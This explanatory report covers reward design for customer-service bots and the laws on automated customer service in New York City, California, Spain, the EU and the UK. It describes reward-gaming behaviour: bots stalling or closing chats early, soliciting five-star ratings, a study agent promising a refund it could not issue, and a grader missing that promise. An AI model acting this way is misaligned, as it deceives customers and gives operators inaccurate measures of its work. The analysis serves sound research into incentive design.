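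The penalty for unsolved exits can also encourage stalling. A bot that can't solve a problem loses 5 points by closing the conversation, but it may avoid that penalty if the customer gives up first and the software doesn't count that as an unsolved exit. If each extra turn loses the bot 1.5 points, it scores better on average by keeping the customer talking whenever she is more than 30% likely to leave during the next turn. The trainer therefore has to apply the penalty no matter who ends the conversation.

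Some bots are rewarded for asking more questions. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) trains a service bot to collect extra information from customers, with 2 points for a successful question and −1 for one that the customer rejects. Ignoring effects on later turns, asking another question has a positive expected reward if the customer is more than one-third likely to answer it. The design has some protection against pestering because it also awards 1.5 points for a "Smart Stop" and its simulated customers can lose patience with repeated questions.

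### What a handoff should earn

The last reward in the table gives 3 points for every handoff, even when the bot could have helped the customer. A better reward is the value of what a human agent would achieve, minus the cost of the agent's time.

If human agents solve 90% of cases, their results are worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 points on the same scale. If their time takes up 10 points per case, a handoff should earn −1.5, or −3 after subtracting the penalty for the turn it uses. Staying for six turns then scores −2 on average, which is better than handing off at once, and both are better than closing at once. If the bot can tell after six turns that it has failed, it can raise its average score from −2 to −1.6 by handing off those customers instead of closing. It should immediately hand off a problem it has no chance of solving, because that scores −3, compared with −6.5 for closing.

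The original 3 points would be correct if a human agent's time were worth only 5.5 points per case. It would then be best to hand off every customer, and the firm would have little use for the bot. The value assigned to an agent's time should also rise when other customers are waiting, because that time is worth more then.

A trainer can also restrict when a handoff earns a reward. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a support agent for a refer-a-friend programme. A handoff or exit could earn points only if the customer's last message seemed to ask for a person, or if the case required no document search and none of the agent's eight attempts at the conversation had looked up customer data. Even then, it earned less if another attempt had produced a better written reply. The reward for a handoff therefore depended partly on what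 the agent could have done itself.

Their experiments also show why rewarding accuracy alone isn't enough. One version of the reward measured only how many of the agent's factual claims were supported by the evidence it retrieved. The agent could score well by answering briefly, ignoring part of the question or deferring to a person. Also rewarding it for covering the facts in human agents' replies raised the share of responses that met the customer's need from 61.8% to 68.3%. But the share of written answers that a language-model judge flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules also rose, from 24.8% to 32.5%.

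The final reward brought that figure down to 8.6%, and the agent gave a written answer in 88.9% of test cases. This reward penalized length only when the agent generated more than 5,000 tokens, and 99% of its teacher model's attempts stayed below that threshold. The penalty multiplied the score instead of subtracting from it, so a worthless answer scored no higher for being short.

The restriction on handoffs can also go wrong because the software detects requests for a person by keywords. A customer who needs a person but doesn't use the expected words may get another written answer.

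### A limit in place of a price

A firm may know how much time it can afford without knowing what a turn is worth. It can then train the bot to solve as many problems as possible while keeping the average number of turns at or below a limit B. The usual method turns the limit into an adjustable price, λ (lambda), and trains the bot to maximise

average reward − λ · (average turns − B)

The trainer raises λ when conversations run over the limit on average and lowers it, though never below zero, when they run under. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) calls such a multiplier the "shadow price" of a budget. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) shows the converse, that fixed penalties on a model's use of computation correspond to limits on that use.

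A limit can therefore cause early endings too. Suppose the example bot again earns 10 points for a solved case. If the limit is six turns or more, λ falls to zero and the bot gains nothing by ending early. If the limit is four, its best policy is to spend six turns with 60% of customers and end the conversation with the other 40% after one. It then solves 56% of cases instead of 80%, and λ settles at 1.2, the per-turn penalty at which the bot was indifferent before.

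A limit on average length is still gentler than a cap on each conversation. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average length of a language model's answers so that the model can use more tokens on harder problems. If half a firm's customers need two turns and the other half need ten, an average limit of six lets the bot finish every conversation, while a cap of six cuts off the customers who need ten. But if the firm lowers the average limit, the bot can solve the most cases by abandoning the customers who need ten turns.

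*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, published in February 2026 by the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes *InteractCS-RL*, a method for training customer-service agents with an adjustable penalty on vouchers rather than time. Simulated customers complain about late, damaged or missing food, and the agent can offer a voucher as compensation. The agent's reward combines the simulated customer's satisfaction with another model's grades for each turn, minus the voucher penalty. During training, a controller adjusts the penalty by comparing the share of conversations that end with a voucher against a target. The adjustment depends on the current gap, the accumulated gap and the latest change in the gap.

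The target was below 30%. Meituan's researchers compared four versions of the smaller agent, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Penalty on vouchers | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusting by a simpler rule | 34.5% | – |
| Adjusting by the full controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The full controller came closest to the target, narrowly missing it, and produced the highest satisfaction. With the simpler rule, the voucher rate swung up and down before settling further above the target. The fixed penalty discouraged vouchers more than necessary. The paper doesn't report how large that penalty was, so a smaller one might have worked as well. The satisfaction scores are close together and came from the simulated customers. The experiment therefore supports adjustable penalties as a way to control a cost, but it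 doesn't show that real customers would be happier or that the method works for controlling time.

A bot rewarded for satisfying customers can do so by giving them vouchers. Before any training on this task, four large models gave vouchers in 70% to 93% of the harder conversations. Limiting vouchers still leaves room for other concessions. In one of the paper's examples, a customer refused to send a photo of his food and demanded a refund. The trained agent had no power to issue refunds but promised to start one immediately. The model that graded the conversation gave it 12 out of 12 for logic, although it was instructed to mark down refund promises. One conversation doesn't show that the voucher limit caused the promise, but an operator that limits one kind of giveaway should check for others.

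Training a bot on real customers' ratings creates a similar pressure. The bot can earn more reward by asking for five stars, or by requesting a rating only when the customer seems pleased. Using a separate system to survey randomly chosen customers would prevent both.

Evidence on time limits comes from agents that carry out tasks without a customer. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete errands in simulated apps by writing code, and to follow instructions in a simple grid world. They limited turns, tool calls or tokens and told the agent at every turn how much it had left. In the app tasks, the agent could declare itself finished, so it could also give up.

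The table compares three of their rewards. The last column shows how far each reward's success rate within the limit fell below the best rate any reward achieved, averaged across the budgets tested.

| Reward | Solved within the limit | Unsolved within the limit | Over the limit | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 points |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 points |
| Dual | 1 | 0 | Up to 1 less than the task reward | 2.92 points |

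*Gate-Neg* gives a higher reward for giving up within the limit than for solving the task just after it. As with the similar limit on answer length described earlier, an agent close to the limit should continue only if it is more likely than not to finish in time. Agents trained this way generally stayed within their limits most often, but they solved somewhat fewer tasks. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the agents hesitant near the limit, but didn't test this directly. Under *Gate*, continuing never lowers the reward, because an overrun and a failure both score zero. *Dual* combines a learned penalty for overrunning with one that grows with the size of the overrun, and a late success never scores below a failure within the limit.

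Rewards that penalized agents from the first turn did no better than *Gate* on average. *Gate* also did better than cutting off training attempts at the limit, which left a gap of 7.56 points. This suggests letting a support bot's training conversations run past the time limit and withholding the reward, instead of stopping them.

Agents also learned to work more efficiently under the limits. When limited to ten turns, the larger agents trained on three of the rewards made about 1.9 tool calls per turn, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 turns. A support bot could save time the same way by looking up the order and both payments at once. It can combine fewer of the steps that depend on the customer, because the answer to one question may determine the next.

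### Waiting for the outcome

A trainer can also withhold the reward until there is evidence that the solution lasted, such as a refund in the company's records or a week without a repeat contact. Under this rule, a bot that promises a refund and closes the chat earns nothing unless the refund arrives.

Repeat contacts are a weaker basis for the reward than records. If only a share r of customers with unsolved problems return and the software recognises them, the average reward gap between solved and unsolved cases shrinks from 10 points to 10r. With a penalty of 1 point per turn, the example bot stays for six turns only if r is above 83%. In the earlier example with a seven-day window, the firm caught 102 of 200 failures, or 51%. At that rate, closing after one turn scores 4.9 and staying scores 3.0, so the bot closes early even though the trainer waited a week to reward it. It would stay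 only if the penalty fell below about 0.6 points per turn.

Waiting for the outcome also slows training. If the reward arrives a week after the conversation, the developer may already have replaced the bot, and the trainer still has to work out which message led to the outcome. A model could predict the outcome from the conversation, but a bot trained on those predictions could learn to sound successful without solving the problem.

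An older method gives rewards during the conversation for steps that lead to a solution. Zhou, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Offline Goal-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning via Policy Gradient*, describe a refund that requires the agent to look up the customer's profile, check eligibility and then start the refund. Their reward has separate penalties for calling the company's systems too late, too early or never. They consider an early call worse than a late one, because the bot may have to guess the details, and a missing call worst. These penalties address haste directly, but they treat the moment when the agent in the recorded conversation made the call as correct, so a bot trained on records of hurried agents would learn their timing. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant searches, not refunds.

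Developers can also train the bot on immediate rewards and use the delayed outcome to decide whether to release it. Stoianov and colleagues compared their agent with the company's existing scripted bot in an eight-day randomised test, with about 17,500 conversations for each.

| Result | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human agent | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
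| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Repeat contacts and errors both fell, which is good evidence that the higher containment rate didn't come mainly from ending conversations early. But two days is a short wait for a programme that gives bonuses later. The test also compared two complete systems, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

### Contracts that refund unsolved cases

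A contract that requires refunds for unsolved cases can make it more profitable for the vendor if its bot keeps working on a problem instead of closing the case early. Suppose a vendor charges $0.99 per closed case and spends 2 cents on each turn. With the example bot, 1,000 cases leave the vendor $970 if the bot closes each case after one turn and $870 if it continues for six. If the vendor must refund every unsolved case, these amounts become $178 and $672.

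The refund works even if the client finds only some of the failures. The five extra turns cost the vendor 10 cents, while solving another 60% of cases protects up to 59 cents in fees. The client therefore needs to identify only about 17% of unsolved cases, compared with the 83% needed when training the example bot on repeat contacts at 1 point per turn. The share is lower because the vendor's cost per turn is small compared with its fee. A refund that covers only customers who return to the same conversation, as Intercom's does, may still catch too few unsolved cases.

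The client and the vendor also need a fair way to decide which cases the bot solved. The client saves money by calling solved cases unsolved, and the vendor earns more by doing the opposite. An independent auditor could check a random sample against the client's records. If the auditor found that 60 of 200 charged cases were unsolved, the vendor would reduce the whole bill by 30%. The margin of error would be about six percentage points, or roughly $600 on a bill for 10,000 cases.

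Penalties heavier than a refund give the vendor a reason to avoid difficult customers. With refunds alone, a six-turn conversation is profitable if the chance of success is above 12%. If the vendor must also pay $1 for each failure, the chance has to be above 56%. The vendor could respond by narrowing the topics the bot accepts or by sending difficult customers straight to the client's staff. To discourage this, the client can pay more for difficult types of problem and count every customer who arrives, including those the bot turns away.

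A vendor paid for solutions may also give away too much of its client's money. If the bot gives a customer a $20 voucher to settle a dispute, the client pays for the voucher and the vendor still collects its fee. The contract should limit such payments or deduct part of them from the fee.

### Testing hard cases separately

An operator that compares versions by their average score can choose one that gives up on difficult customers. The example bot's 80% success rate could come from solving 95% of the easiest four-fifths of cases and 20% of the hardest fifth. Suppose a new version closes all the hard cases after one turn and solves none of them. Its overall success rate falls only to 76%, and its conversations become one turn shorter on average. If a solution earns 10 points and each turn loses 1, the new version averages 0.4 points less from solutions but loses 1 point less to turns, so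 the operator would choose it. Testing the hard cases separately would reveal that their success rate had fallen from 20% to zero.

Stoianov and colleagues built such a test from 500 conversations that the old bot had failed to automate and a human agent had handled. They later repeated it with 500 newer conversations and got similar results. The test scores only the bot's next response, though, so it can't detect a bot that starts well and gives up a few turns later.

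Labels such as "hard" also need checking. Meituan's harder set of simulated customers was only slightly less cooperative than its easier one, with intended averages of 2.95 and 3.10 on a five-point scale. The main difference was that customers in the harder set mostly insisted on a full refund, which the agent couldn't give. The harder set is therefore useful for testing how the agent handles having to refuse a request, but it is a poor test of whether the agent keeps working on a problem it could solve.

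Persisting with a hard case isn't always right either. Under the turn and handoff penalties worked out earlier, working for six turns on a problem with a 20% chance of success scores −11, while handing it off immediately scores −3. The test should therefore include problems that the bot can't solve, give credit for handing them off, and follow the customer until the human agent has finished. The operator also has to replace the cases regularly, because a team that keeps choosing versions by the same test will end up with a bot that does better on the test than with customers.

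## Legal duties on automated customer service

A firm that saves money when customers give up has little reason to check whether its bot solves problems, unless the law requires it. Lawmakers have mostly regulated things that are easier to observe than whether a problem was solved, such as how long a customer waits or whether she can reach a person. The UK's financial regulator goes further and holds firms responsible for how customers fare.

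| Rule | Firms covered | What it measures | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's proposed rule | Firms serving consumers in the city | Access to a person, and whether answers address the question | Restitution, plus fines of $525 to $3,500 | Proposal |
| California's AB 1609 | Firms with revenue above $500 million | Access to a person, and waiting time | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each further violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
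| US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) plan | Phone, cable and satellite companies | Access to a person in the US, and waiting time | The FCC's general power to fine | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Large firms and providers of basic services | Waiting time, access to a person, and a deadline for complaints | Generally €150 to €100,000 | Passed in December 2025, with a year to adapt |
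| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Firms selling financial services at a distance | Access to a person | Set by each member state | Applies since June 2026 |
| UK Consumer Duty | Financial firms with retail customers | The result for the customer | Fines without a fixed ceiling, and compensation | In force since July 2023 |

### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published its proposed rules for automated customer service on 20 October 2026. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* reports that they cover traditional phone menus as well as AI chatbots and may apply to firms outside the city that communicate with its residents. "Customer service" includes help with refunds, billing, complaints and cancellations. According to La Nación's *Mamdani quiere obligar a las empresas a ofrecer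 atención humana*, the rules apply wherever technology handles all or a substantial part of the communication.

A firm would have to tell customers promptly that they are dealing with an automated system. It also could not claim to offer customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their questions, or giving them "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information" (quoted in The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda*, 2026).

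The proposal also requires firms to let customers reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button or saying a command. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) notes that customers would not have to justify the request. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the firm could offer an alternative, such as a phone number or a way to leave a message. If a firm provides neither a person nor an alternative, the city would presume a violation unless the firm shows otherwise. This requirement should be easy to enforce because an inspector can check for the button or command without judging any conversation.

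Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, describes an anonymous public comment from someone who had to yell at a pharmacy's phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message about a prescription. The commenter asked only for a voicemail inbox, not an immediate conversation. The proposal would allow voicemail when no one can take the call, as long as the firm says when it will reply.

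Firms would have to keep machine-readable records of customer interactions for at least three years. The fine would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second, and $3,500 for later violations within two years of a previous penalty. Affected customers could also receive restitution.

The proposal might not have helped the customer with the double charge. If the chat had a button for reaching a person, the shop met that duty even though she didn't press it. One unhelpful link probably doesn't count as "repeated". But the records could show that the bot had sent the same link to hundreds of customers with duplicate charges. That would make a stronger case if the city counts repetition across customers as well as within a conversation.

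The rule was still a proposal on 26 November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). National Law Review and La Nación date the public hearing to 19 November, while The Legal 500, writing on 30 October, gives 18 December, so the city may have postponed it. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the rule would not cover national banks or airlines, but National Law Review treats the question of national banks as open.

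### Other rights to reach a person

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Right to Human Customer Service Act, AB 1609, three weeks before New York City published its proposal. The act requires large companies to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes of a request or schedule a callback for a specific time within one business day. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that the law also limits each hold to 15 minutes and total hold time to an hour. A company that misses the 15-minute deadline still complies if it makes a reasonable effort. Hospitals and credit bureaus are exempt, and companies that had no phone line at the start of 2026 need not add one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law.

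The FCC's plan mainly concerns call centres abroad. Customers would have the right to transfer to a representative in the US, and according to Mondaq's *Press 1 For America*, companies could not make them wait longer than callers initially routed to the US. Companies would have to report waiting times and dropped calls. Records of dropped calls could expose agents who hang up, as some did at the Israeli bank, if companies separate those calls from the ones that customers end. *FCC Proposes Sweeping New “Call Center Onshoring” Rules* (Marashlian, 2026) gives 22 June 2026 as the final deadline for comments.

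AnswerConnect, which sells answering services staffed by people, told the FCC that restrictions on foreign agents could lead companies to replace them with AI. Its *FCC Call Center Proposal Could Accelerate AI in Customer Service* (2026) cites the company's own survey of 6,000 consumers, in which 83% preferred a person to AI. AnswerConnect would benefit from rules that favour human agents, but its argument is plausible because limiting cheap human labour makes bots relatively cheaper. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would address bots more directly by giving callers a right to move from an AI system to a person in the US.

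In the European Union, Directive 2023/2673 gives people buying financial services online a right to human intervention when the seller uses a tool such as a chatbot. The right applies before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. It doesn't cover ordinary shops. The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the European Commission has been preparing, could create a wider right.

Rules about reaching a person are older than chatbots. New York State's cable rule, *Telephone availability and answer standards; customer service center* (N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs.), lets a machine answer the phone outside business hours but requires a trained representative to respond on the next business day.

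A right to speak to a person makes it harder for a firm to save money by trapping customers in menu loops like those the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described at banks in 2023. The right doesn't ensure that the person can help. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, questions whether representatives will solve problems if they have to follow a script or lack authority. The Alibaba experiment, in which better-informed agents did not reduce repeat contacts, supports his doubt.

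### How time limits can encourage early endings

Spain's law requires large companies to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. It also gives callers the right to speak to a person, and an outside auditor checks the company's service each year. Waiting time is easy to measure because the phone system records when a call arrives and when someone answers. But a company can shorten its queue by rushing customers who have already got through.

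The California Chamber of Commerce raised this objection to AB 1609. Suppose 120 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes six minutes. Eleven agents can serve only 110 of them, so the queue grows by ten customers an hour and the wait passes 15 minutes in under three hours. Adding a twelfth agent would stop the queue growing. Telling the 11 agents to finish in five and a half minutes would also stop it and would be cheaper for the company, but it may leave some problems unsolved.

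Despite the Chamber's objection, the law may not make service worse. California companies can also book callbacks, and because the law allows for reasonable effort, they need not be fined for one afternoon of long waits. The American bank's records also suggest that long queues don't always make agents hurry, though its agents were not working under a legal limit.

The 15-minute period begins only when the customer asks for a person, so a bot that closes the chat before then helps the company's record. The law reduces this problem by requiring a clear option to talk to a person on every channel during business hours, but a customer who believes the bot's promise of a refund has no reason to ask for one.

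The Spanish law also sets deadlines for complaints, giving companies 15 working days to resolve most of them and five for wrongful charges. If a large Spanish shop had charged the customer twice, the five-day limit would give it a reason to deal with her complaint promptly, but the limit wouldn't help her if she gave up without complaining.

A complaint deadline can also favour a quick refusal. Suppose a company can settle 80 of 100 billing complaints in time, but needs another week to get bank records for the other 20. It meets the deadline in 80% of cases if it keeps working on those 20, but in every case if it rejects them on the last day. The *Gate-Neg* reward tested by Lamb and colleagues gave task agents the same incentive.

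The UK's complaint rules for financial firms reduce the pressure to end complaints early. A firm normally has eight weeks to send a final response, but if it needs longer it can write to explain the delay and tell the customer that she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can overturn a bad refusal. A firm that settles a complaint within three business days can use a procedure with less paperwork, but only if the customer has indicated that she accepts its answer. It can't use this procedure just because she has stopped replying.

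### Making firms responsible for the result

The Consumer Duty, set by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires financial firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Their support must meet customers' needs and must not put unreasonable barriers in the way of someone who wants to complain, cancel or switch. Firms must monitor customer outcomes, and their boards must review a report on those outcomes at least once a year.

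If the shop in the example were a bank, the Duty would require it to consider whether customers with duplicate charges were getting their money back. Showing that the chat was short or that a person was available would not be enough. One missing refund would not necessarily be a breach, because the Duty requires firms to act reasonably and doesn't guarantee every customer a good result.

This duty gives a firm the least reason to close cases early, but it is also the hardest to enforce. The FCA can check waiting times from a phone log, but to judge a result it may need the conversation, the customer's account records and sometimes the customer's description of what happened. Enforcement also depends heavily on the firm's monitoring, and a firm that uses containment or repeat contacts as its measure will miss customers who gave up.

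New York City's ban on "unresponsive" answers raises a similar difficulty, because an inspector would need payment records as well as the required records of conversations. For a clearly defined problem such as a duplicate charge, a regulator could check the result almost as easily as a deadline, by counting the duplicate charges a firm had not refunded after 30 days. Advice about a loan or a technical fault would be much harder to judge this way.

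### Objections to New York City's rule

Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. This is a fair objection to the ban on unresponsive answers, because companies can't be sure which answers the city will count as unresponsive. It is a weak objection to the requirement to give customers a way to reach a person, which applies whether or not the bot solved the problem.

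Vague standards worry companies more if customers can sue over them. The city is considering a separate bill, the POWER Act, that would let consumers and nonprofits bring such cases, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 10,000 customers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million, thousands of times the city's own fines for a few offences. National Law Review warns that breaches of the chatbot rule could support these claims, depending on the bill's final wording.

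Companies also object to the cost, which Levitin warns may raise prices. Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys already offer tools for passing customers to people, so adding the button should be cheap for many firms. Staffing the queue will probably cost more. California limits its law to big companies, while New York City's announcement mentions no minimum size, according to Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules*.

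An easy route to a person could also slow service for everyone who uses it. Suppose a bot answers 500 simple questions an hour and passes 100 difficult ones to staff. If a tenth of the customers with simple questions press the button instead, the staff have 150 customers an hour to help, and people with difficult problems wait longer. The city's proposal would limit this by having firms give an estimated wait, so that a customer who only wants to know a shop's opening hours can choose to stay with the bot.

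In reply to the business objections, consumer advocates and former regulators argue that companies should answer for the effects of the technology they use. Samuel Levine, the commissioner behind New York City's proposal, says that some companies use automation to ignore complaints, obstruct refunds and avoid correcting bills. In its announcement, the city cited older Gartner research in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Newer bots may do better, but the gap is a reason to give customers an easy way to reach a person, especially about billing problems.
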